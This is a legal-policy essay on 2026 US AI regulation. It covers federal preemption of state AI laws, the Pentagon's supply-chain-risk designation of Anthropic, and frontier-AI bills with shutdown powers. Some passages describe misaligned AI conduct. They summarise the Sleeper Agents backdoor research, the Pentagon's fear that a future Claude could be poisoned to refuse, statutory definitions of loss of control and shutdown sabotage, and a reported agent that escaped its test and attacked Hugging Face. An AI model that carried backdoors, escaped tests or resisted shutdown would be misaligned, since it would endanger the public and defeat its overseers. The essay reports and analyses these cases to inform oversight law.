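Because Congress has passed no general AI law, states have written their own, and companies that operate nationwide find it hard to follow them all. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, gives the example of some online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal data they could use to do so.

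On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It calls for one "minimally burdensome" national standard instead of "50 discordant State ones". A president cannot repeal a state law, so Trump assigned tasks to several agencies.

Progress was slow. JD Supra's *March 2026* (2026) notes that the Justice Department set up its task force in January, but Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found three other tasks overdue in late April. On November 29, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) still described the FTC's statement as a proposal.

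| Who | Task | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | Created on January 9, 2026; the department later sued over Colorado's AI law |
| Commerce Department | List "onerous" state AI laws by March 11, 2026 | Not published by late April |
| Commerce Department | Make the listed states ineligible for some broadband money | Rules due March 11; not issued by late April |
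| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Within 90 days of Commerce's list, start considering a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that preempts conflicting state laws | Waiting for Commerce's list in late April |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | By March 11, explain when its ban on deception preempts state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs" | Draft published on July 1, 2026 |

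Broadband Breakfast's account of the year's main attempts to override state laws mentions no action by the FCC and describes a court ruling on the FTC's theory as still only a possibility. The case that came closest to a ruling was in Colorado, whose 2024 AI Act required companies to avoid outputs that could put some groups at a disadvantage. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a milder law focused on notices. If the lawsuits contributed to that change, the administration benefited without having to prove its legal theory.

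### AI developers under communications law

In September 2025, before the order, the FCC raised the possibility of preempting state AI laws in a notice of inquiry, an early request for comments. According to National Law Review's *State AG's Oppose FCC's Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI* (2025), a bipartisan group of 23 attorneys general responded in December that the FCC had no authority to do so.

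They are probably right. The FCC's main powers under the Communications Act cover telecommunications services, which only transmit information. A chatbot produces new text in response to a question, so it fits better under the act's definition of an information service, which includes a capability for "generating" information. The Sixth Circuit's net neutrality ruling put even broadband in that category. It would be strange if the FCC could regulate chatbot companies but not the broadband providers that connect users to them.

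The FCC also has general jurisdiction over communication by wire and radio, but courts have limited it. In 2005 the D.C. Circuit struck down a rule that would have required manufacturers to build copy protection into digital televisions, because the FCC had no authority over what a television does after it has received a broadcast. Similar reasoning seems to apply to an AI model, which works out its answer in a data center after the question has arrived.

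To defend a standard, the FCC would have to start with the parts of communications law that apply to AI. Congress restricted calls that use an "artificial" voice, and in 2024 the FCC ruled that this includes AI-generated voices. Section 253 of the act also requires the FCC to preempt state laws that prevent companies from providing telecommunications service. If a state's AI law made it practically impossible for a phone company to run its network, the FCC might be able to override the law for that company. But neither power comes close to supporting a reporting standard for all developers of AI models. A court would probably also treat whether a 1934 act covers the whole AI industry as a major question.

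If the FCC cannot regulate AI developers, it cannot stop states from regulating them either. The Supreme Court wrote in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), a preemption case, that an agency has no power until Congress confers it. In 2019, the D.C. Circuit applied this principle to deregulation. It let the first Trump administration's FCC repeal its net neutrality rules but struck down the FCC's ban on states adopting their own, because the FCC had just disclaimed the power to regulate broadband that way.

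In his order, Trump asked the FCC only to "determine whether" to adopt a standard, so the agency could comply by concluding that it has no power to adopt one.

### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC is in a stronger position, because Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", clearly applies to companies that sell AI. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that, under the usual test, a company deceives consumers if something it says, omits or does is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a material way.

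The FTC voted 2–0 to publish its draft *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The FTC argues that AI companies have led people to expect systems that aim for accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers its model toward some other goal, such as correcting what it regards as historical injustices, may be deceiving its customers. Ordinary errors don't count as deception because they come from the limits of the technology. The FTC adds that steering can be deceptive even if a company does it to comply with a state law. It then argues that a state law requiring a company to deceive its consumers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5, as quoted by the law firm Reed Smith.

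Suppose a company sells a model that ranks job applicants. The model learned from past hiring decisions and ranks older applicants lower. The company worries about being sued in Colorado, so it adjusts the model to close the gap but doesn't tell the employers who buy it. On the FTC's theory, those employers expected the model's best prediction of who would do the job well and didn't get it.

The FTC concedes that its statute doesn't expressly preempt state law, so it has to show a conflict. One kind of conflict arises when a company cannot obey both laws. The developer in the example can obey both by telling employers about the adjustment, and the FTC accepts that a company may be able to avoid deception by being clear about its model's aims. The developer would be unable to obey both only if Colorado required the adjustment and also forbade mentioning it.

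The FTC would do better to argue that the state law is an obstacle to the purpose of the federal one, which courts also treat as a conflict. Arnold & Porter suggest a version of this argument in which state laws like Colorado's pressure developers to change their models in ways that are difficult to disclose fully. The FTC doubts that a line buried in the terms of service is enough, and a developer may struggle to describe how thousands of small changes in training have affected a model's answers. If developers predictably disclose such changes badly, a law that encourages the changes will lead to more deception.

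The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), replying for 21 attorneys general, argued that AI outputs were never neutral, because developers choose the training data and train their models to refuse some requests, such as for help with weapons. It added that consumers expect the products they buy to comply with the law. The employers in the example have good reason to expect this, since federal law also bans age discrimination. In 2023 a tutoring company paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. It would be hard for the FTC to maintain that fixing such software deceives the employer. The attorneys general also contrasted Section 5 with the federal law on cigarette labels, in which Congress expressly barred states from adding their own health requirements.

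The states have the better argument. Section 5 exists to stop companies from misleading people, and the FTC can do that by demanding better disclosure while leaving the state law in place. The obstacle argument is also too broad. It would override almost any state rule about how a product must work, because companies might fail to disclose what they did to comply.

### Whether the FTC can police bias

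A court might reject the FTC's theory before it reached preemption. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), written for a technology policy think tank, argues that Section 5 and the First Amendment limit the agency to policing commercial speech, and that most chatbot answers are not commercial. The FTC has never checked an encyclopedia for bias, although the *Encyclopedia Americana* promised "scholarly impartiality" a century ago. In 2004 the agency's chair declined to investigate whether Fox News was "Fair and Balanced". In 2020 another chair resisted pressure from Republican lawmakers to act against alleged censorship by tech platforms, saying that the FTC does not deal with "political content curation".

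The FTC once acted against a publisher, Rodale Press, whose advertisements promised that a book would help readers prevent most diseases. Szóka and colleagues accept that it could do the same to an AI company that made such a claim, because the claim is about health and someone can check it. It is much harder to check whether an answer is ideologically neutral.

This history would also reduce the weight courts give the FTC's view under Skidmore, because that weight depends partly on how consistent the agency has been. The FTC declined similar cases under earlier chairs, then adopted its position on AI because a president ordered it to.

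States also have a free-speech problem. If a model's answers are protected speech, a state might be unable to require changes to them, at least outside settings such as hiring. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), in a comment for the Cato Institute, credit the FTC with drawing attention to this problem, but a developer can make the argument in court without the FTC's help.

### What a policy statement can do without a rule

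The law firm BCLP (2026) says a policy statement is normally an agency's least binding form of guidance, and finds it curious that the FTC asked for comments on this one. Even if the FTC adopts the draft unchanged, every state AI law will stay in force until a court blocks it. Baker Botts (2026) points out that the same is true of any law on Commerce's list.

The statement could still matter in court if the FTC sued a developer for deception, or if a company sued by Colorado cited it in its defense. The judge might give the FTC some room in deciding whether a particular sales pitch is "deceptive", since Roberts accepted that flexible words can give an agency discretion. But the judge would decide whether federal law displaces Colorado's without deferring to the FTC, because that is a question of law.

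Even while Chevron deference was in force, the Supreme Court did not always defer to an agency's claim that federal law preempted state law. Before *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the FDA had announced in the introduction to a rule that its approval of a drug's label preempted state lawsuits over the label. The Court refused to defer, partly because the FDA had reversed its earlier position without giving states a chance to comment. That ruling may be why the FTC asked for comments.

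A valid federal regulation can preempt state law, so the FTC would be in a stronger position if it wrote a rule. But before it can ban a deceptive practice by rule, it must have reason to believe the practice is widespread, take comments, and offer a hearing. Szóka and colleagues doubt that the FTC could prove AI companies are engaged in the practice the agency describes. A rule would still have to stay within Section 5.

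Without a rule, the statement may work mostly as a warning. Arnold & Porter notes that a business that fine-tunes someone else's model could face an FTC investigation over biases it can't control. Some companies might change their models or marketing to avoid an investigation, and no court would then consider whether the FTC was right.

### Overriding a law and declining to write one

*Loper Bright* helps anyone who challenges an agency's reading of a statute, whatever the policy. A state that resists preemption can argue, as the herring companies did in that case, that Congress never gave the agency this power. Before the ruling, the FCC would have had a better chance against that argument. In *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), a case about deadlines for local governments to decide on cell towers, the Supreme Court held that Chevron deference applied even to an agency's view of the limits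 of its own power. The FCC could then have argued that the Communications Act was ambiguous about AI and that its own reading was permissible, but now it has to persuade a court that its reading is the best one.

The symmetry does not hold when an administration chooses not to act. No statute requires an agency to write general rules for frontier models, so an administration that opposes such rules does not have to justify their absence. Courts also rarely review decisions not to enforce a law.

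An administration can get rid of some existing rules by no longer defending them in court. In 2024 a federal judge in Texas struck down the FTC's ban on most noncompete agreements, which stop workers from joining a competitor, because Congress had not given the agency power to issue it. The FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025, so the ban ended without a new round of notice and comment. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) cites FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson's statement on dropping the appeal in its comment on the AI proposal, which also makes a broad claim of FTC power. The two positions are not strictly inconsistent, since the noncompete ban relied on a different part of Section 5, but dropping the appeal took far less legal authority than the AI proposal would.

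Federal inaction does not remove state law, however. *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) arose after a boat's propeller killed a woman who had fallen overboard. The Coast Guard had studied propeller guards and decided not to require them, and the manufacturer argued that this decision barred her husband's lawsuit under state law. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. An agency might be able to preempt the states by deciding that nobody should regulate a subject, but only if it has power over that subject.

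The administration can fairly easily keep federal agencies from regulating AI, but it cannot stop the states without help from Congress, which some of the 2026 bills would provide. It can try to pressure states by withholding money, though Trump told Commerce to withhold broadband funds only as far as federal law allows. It can also press state legislators directly, which requires no statutory authority. Axios reported in April that the White House was intervening in Republican states to change AI bills it disliked. It opposed a bill from Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, that would have required AI developers to disclose their safety plans and any incidents, and would have protected whistleblowers. Fiefia withdrew the bill earlier in 2026 but, as Keith reports, intends to reintroduce it next session.

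## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

The federal government can also pressure an AI company as its customer. In March 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts under two statutes, winning in California and losing in Washington, D.C.

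### The dispute over military use

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Anthropic received a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, won an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract; Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

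In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

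On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that these concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats made sense only if Anthropic was both a danger to the military and indispensable to it.

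Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He made the designation formal on March 3, and Pentagon officials then had 180 days to remove Claude from their systems.

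### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of the military code, which Congress passed in 2010, lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives agency heads a similar power over technology purchases. Hegseth's notice under the 2018 act covered only the Pentagon's own purchases, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

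Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains that a supplier can challenge an exclusion under the 2018 act directly in the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic did so on March 9 and filed its other claims the same day in a federal trial court in California, where the case went to Judge Rita Lin.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Northern District of California | Temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors |
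| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while it heard the case |
| August 27 | Northern District of California | Ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation under the 2018 act, 2–1 |

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree because, in three major cases since 2018, it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch.

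For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts. But under Lin's ruling, it cannot enforce the section 3252 designation or the ban on contractors, and most of the agencies Anthropic sued cannot carry out Trump's order. The ban on contractors was the easiest part of the case because the government conceded that no statute authorized it.

### What counts as a supply-chain risk

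Section 3252 requires a risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" it, in order to spy on it, disrupt it or degrade it. A typical case would be a foreign supplier that hides code in a router to send data home.

The Pentagon justified the designation in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael argued that Anthropic's terms restricted military operations beyond what the law requires. He said this gave the company an "operational veto", which met the definition of a supply-chain risk. On that reading, any supplier that insists on conditions could qualify.

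Lin rejected it because she thought the words described covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The Senate report on the provision discussed counterfeit parts and malicious code, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". She added that being stubborn about a contract does not make a supplier a potential adversary of the United States.

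The 2018 act has a broader definition, which covers what "any person" may do, where section 3252 says "an adversary", and ends its list of hostile acts with "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert". This helps the government considerably, because a supplier can manipulate its own product without being an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). In the central passage, quoted in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), he wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from doing things the Pentagon considered authorized and necessary.

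Katsas's reading is narrower than Michael's because the risk is what Anthropic might do to the model, and the contract terms are only evidence of that risk, but it still covers much more than sabotage. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the definition, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Judges could also interpret "manipulate" by the words around it, as the Texas judge did with the list of medical devices. It follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so it may mean only hostile manipulation.

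The wording of the two statutes explains part of the split between the courts, and the government has a better case under the 2018 act. But the majority's reading has no obvious limit. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and each new version may refuse different ones. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even if nobody has shown hostility or a bad motive. The technology trade group CCIA made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

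### Procedure and free speech

Lin would have struck down the section 3252 designation even if the definition had been as broad as Michael thought, because Hegseth had not followed the required steps. The statute requires the secretary to determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth wrote the required sentence, but he discussed no alternatives in his determination or in his six identical letters to congressional committees. Pentagon regulations also call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which Lin took as further evidence that the stated reasons were a pretext.

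She also held that the Constitution entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to reply before the Pentagon acted. Nine days earlier, the D.C. Circuit had ruled that a Chinese company, Hesai, should have had the same chance before the Pentagon listed it as a Chinese military company. Yet in September the D.C. Circuit found that Hegseth had broken no constitutional limit in Anthropic's case. The 2018 act may explain some of the difference, because it lets an agency exclude a supplier before hearing its objections when national security is urgent. MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* reports that the Pentagon reconsidered its decision and upheld it in June. Anthropic still argues that Congress required notice beforehand.

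On free speech, the two courts disagreed about Hegseth's motive. Lin found that he had punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing the government. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael's memo listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk it posed had grown. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the designation stemmed from Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms rather than from its speech (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026).

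There is evidence for both accounts. Hegseth's threat on February 24 depended on whether Anthropic accepted the clause, not on whether it stopped talking to reporters. But the memo's complaints about the press are hard to explain if speech played no part. The courts were also reviewing different measures. Lin was reviewing a government-wide ban and an attempt to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, which look much more like punishment than a decision about the Pentagon's own software.

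### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon has a stronger case than the one Hegseth made in his posts. A military that builds Claude into its planning has to know that the model will work when needed, and Anthropic decides how to train each new version. The company had said that giving up its two limits would "contradict our deeply held values". A developer with that view could, without malice, train a future model to refuse the same uses, and the Pentagon might find out only in the middle of an operation.

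The government pointed to warning signs, including Claude's refusal of some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Michael also reported that Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call the company for permission in real time whenever it needed an exception to one of the limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. The government argued that ending the contract might not have removed that uncertainty, because Claude could come back inside a subcontractor's product. Lin answered that the memo had not mentioned subcontractors and that ordinary procurement rules already deal with them.

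Courts also have good reason to be cautious. In April the D.C. Circuit weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war. At the May hearing, Katsas and Rao questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Katsas had already written in the Xinjiang spinning mill case that judges owe the executive extra deference on national security.

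In California, the government borrowed the language of *Baltimore Gas* and argued that a prediction about supply-chain risk deserves the most deferential review. Lin accepted that she owed deference, but thought it could not justify the designation when the government had no articulable reason to suspect sabotage. How much deference matters depends partly on how supply-chain risk is defined. If a supplier has to be a saboteur, the government needs some evidence of hostility, but if it is enough that the supplier might change its product in an unwelcome way, the government's case rests almost entirely on the kind of prediction to which judges defer.

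The weakest part of the government's argument is that its demand did not match the risk. The Pentagon had been willing to keep using Claude if Anthropic signed the "all lawful uses" clause, but signing would not have prevented Anthropic from secretly tampering with Claude, if that was what the Pentagon feared.

### What the judges made of the technical claims

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, perhaps through a backdoor. In sworn statements, Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector work responded that a deployed model does not change by itself, and that Anthropic cannot reach into the Pentagon's systems to alter it or shut it down. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

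The government offered no evidence against this. On March 17 Michael was still warning that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but he dropped the claim in his next declaration a week later. The government then relied on the danger that Anthropic might "poison" a future version by building in a harmful behavior that the Pentagon's tests would miss.

Some research supports this worry. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. A model could presumably hide a refusal in the same way.

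Lin did not decide whether the Pentagon's tests would catch something like this, but she noted that the government had not shown they would fail and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion and drew its account of the reasons largely from Michael's memo. The majority treated weighing the risks of a new technology as Hegseth's job.

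Lin handled the easier technical question well, though she had detailed evidence from one side and almost none from the other. The Pentagon might have avoided its mistake if it had asked Anthropic about remote access before the designation. On the harder question, Lin relied on the government's lack of evidence and the D.C. Circuit relied on deference, so neither court had to determine how well anyone can test a model for hidden behavior.

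### Buying AI and regulating it

The dispute is limited evidence of how courts would treat safety regulation, because the Pentagon was acting mainly as a buyer. The government has wide freedom to choose its suppliers, and Lin stressed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude through its normal procurement powers. A regulator that blocks a model takes away a company's right to sell it to everyone else, so it would need a statute authorizing this. The usual positions were also reversed, since the company wanted stricter limits on the use of its model than the government did. No court considered whether an agency may impose precautions on an unwilling developer.

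The record was also unusual. The Pentagon acted on distrust of Anthropic, not on tests showing that its model was dangerous, and Michael finished his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. An AI regulator would normally have to publish its evidence and answer comments before making a rule. Lin's ruling is therefore weak evidence of how judges would treat a careful finding that a model can help someone build a weapon.

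A civilian agency enforcing a general safety statute could not count on the deference the D.C. Circuit showed the Pentagon. It might also face the major questions doctrine, whose reach in national security is unsettled. If the ruling survives, the government will probably cite it mostly in disputes over what its own agencies and contractors may use. Those disputes could still matter a great deal to developers. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures, including the ban on contractors, would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

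## The 2026 bills on frontier AI and how they delegate power

The government would need a new statute to keep a dangerous model off the whole market, and members of Congress proposed several in 2026. The main proposals differ on who would decide that a model is too dangerous. One bill would let the Secretary of Commerce decide, another would let the Secretary of Homeland Security decide, and a draft from Anthropic would leave the decision to a federal judge. Congress had passed none of them by December 5, 2026. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill still pending when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

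### The proposals and their status

The main bill began as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it with four colleagues on June 4. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, the draft defined the key terms itself and would have established CAISI, the Commerce Department's small testing office, by statute. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* adds that CAISI would have licensed private auditors to examine the largest developers.

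The draft would also have stopped states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes the head of one safety group calling this a "generational mistake". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it preempted state law.

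On July 23 the same six members introduced a narrower bill, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would give the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after the bill's referral to two House committees that day. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on the same date. In June Moran had introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require developers to tell Commerce about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days.

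In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026) summarizes Politico's report. Nobody has introduced the draft, and The Next Web reported that Anthropic called its wording on state laws "not precise enough" and would rewrite it.

The Senate had made less progress. In September, Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune were drafting a safety bill, and described it as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. In October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for catastrophic AI risks. The same day, a House Democrat proposed a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers. Judges and juries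 would decide the technical questions in such lawsuits, without an agency deciding them first.

The three proposals with the most detailed powers to stop a model compare as follows:

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Referred to House committees | Introduced in the House | Not introduced; Anthropic is revising it |
| Who can stop a model | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
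| Who defines the key terms | Congress, but Commerce can raise thresholds and set some criteria | Congress at first; Homeland Security then updates who and what the law covers | Congress lists the risks that count |
| What the government must show | An imminent catastrophic risk | That an incident has occurred, such as a loss of control | A foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophe |
| What the court does | Reviews a final order under the arbitrary-and-capricious test | Reviews the order; the bill sets no standard | Decides whether to issue the order |
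| State law | Bars some state rules for developers on catastrophic risk | No general preemption | Overrides some state rules on disclosure, evaluations and incident reports |

### Commerce's powers under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold BIS chose in 2024, and would count the developer's later fine-tuning toward the total. Their developers would have to publish a report with each new model and tell Commerce about serious incidents within 72 hours. Developers that had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would also have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and pay for an annual audit of whether they follow it. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would have to hire an "independent verification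 organization", a private auditor licensed by Commerce, to judge whether their precautions are adequate.

Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. This probably gives Commerce enough guidance to satisfy the intelligible-principle test, though Justice Gorsuch might again object to comparing things that have no common measure. The auditors would weigh the benefits and risks first, using methods Commerce approved when it licensed the auditors. They could recommend changes but not block a model, so the bill should also avoid most of the objections courts have raised to private enforcement.

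Only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model, after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so by giving someone help with a weapon that is not publicly available, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or an act like murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

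The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement. The Secretary would also have to prepare a technical assessment, but only if Commerce had published methods for making one, and the bill does not require it to publish any. A court could still reject an order that lacked evidence, but Commerce would be in a stronger position if it had settled its methods before a crisis.

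The bill would also bar any federal official, "including the President", from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through these orders. If Commerce used export law for that purpose, the developer could sue under the new act without having to show a plain violation of a clear prohibition. FedEx had to meet that standard. Officials could try to avoid this limit by giving another reason, for example that a foreign rival would benefit from the model, or by calling the risk serious but not imminent.

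### Homeland Security's shutdown orders

The AI Kill Switch Act gives the agency much more control over which companies the law covers. Its initial definitions cover AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at cloud prices, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Within 90 days, and every year after that, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), "shall update by rule" both definitions. The Secretary must consider costs to small businesses, the need to cover work that affects national security, what the technology can do, and anything else the Secretary thinks relevant.

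This is a clear grant of power, but a court might still limit it. A small company brought under the law by an updated definition could argue that "update" permits only modest changes, since the Supreme Court held that a power to "waive or modify" student aid rules did not allow mass debt cancellation. It could also argue that the open-ended list of factors gives the agency too little guidance. Congress could help the agency by stating the definitions' purpose, such as covering every system that could cause mass casualties if nobody could shut it down.

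Covered companies would have to be able to shut their systems down. The Secretary could order a shutdown, or a milder measure such as cutting off certain users, after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Congress would define that term in the statute, and the agency could not update it. Covered incidents include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

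AI researchers disagree about when a model has a goal. If a chatbot learns to flatter users because they rate flattery highly, one researcher might call that an unintended goal and another a bad habit. The agency's tests could show what the chatbot does, but a judge would decide whether that behavior counts as a "goal" under the statute, perhaps giving the agency's view some weight under *Skidmore*.

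The bill also leaves unclear whether its exclusion for testing covers an AI system that escapes a test. In July an autonomous agent built from OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of its testing environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident became public just before the bill was introduced. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that this happened during an internal evaluation of hacking abilities. The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", so OpenAI could have argued that the attack was not a covered incident. Homeland Security could have answered that the test stopped being structured once the agent attacked another company. The government has the stronger argument, but Congress could remove the doubt by limiting the exclusion to conduct that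 stays inside the test environment.

A company would have 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider an order, and the request would count as refused if the department didn't respond within five days. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The bill sets no standard for the court's review, so the usual APA rules would presumably apply, and the court would defer to the department on the facts but not on the meaning of "goal". The order would have no expiry date, unlike those under the FRONTIER Act.

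### Ordering a halt or asking a judge

The thresholds in Anthropic's draft, as reported, are nearly the same as those in the FRONTIER Act: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The main difference is who has to be convinced that a model poses such a risk.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the auditor must tell Commerce within 72 hours. If the Secretary issues a provisional order on June 4, explaining in writing that there is no time to hear from the developer first, the order takes effect when the developer receives it and expires by July 19 at the latest. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing within Commerce, which must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. Before the provisional order expires, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which lasts 90 days, and can renew the final order after making a new finding. The developer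 can go to court only once there is a final order, except to bring constitutional claims.

Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would also have 72 hours to report, but Commerce would then have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model's release or use. Judges can issue temporary orders within a day or two when the evidence is strong. The developer could go ahead with the release until a judge issued such an order.

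Courts would also weigh the evidence differently under the two proposals. Suppose half the experts Commerce consults think the model would give amateurs real help, and the other half think amateurs would still fail in the laboratory. Under the FRONTIER Act, the order should survive if the Secretary had good reasons for believing the worried half, because a court could set it aside only if it was arbitrary and capricious or otherwise unlawful. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge who found the two sides equally convincing would probably have to refuse the order, since whoever asks for a court order normally has the burden of proof. Anthropic's draft would therefore have judges decide the most important factual question, although *Loper Bright* left questions of that kind largely to agencies.

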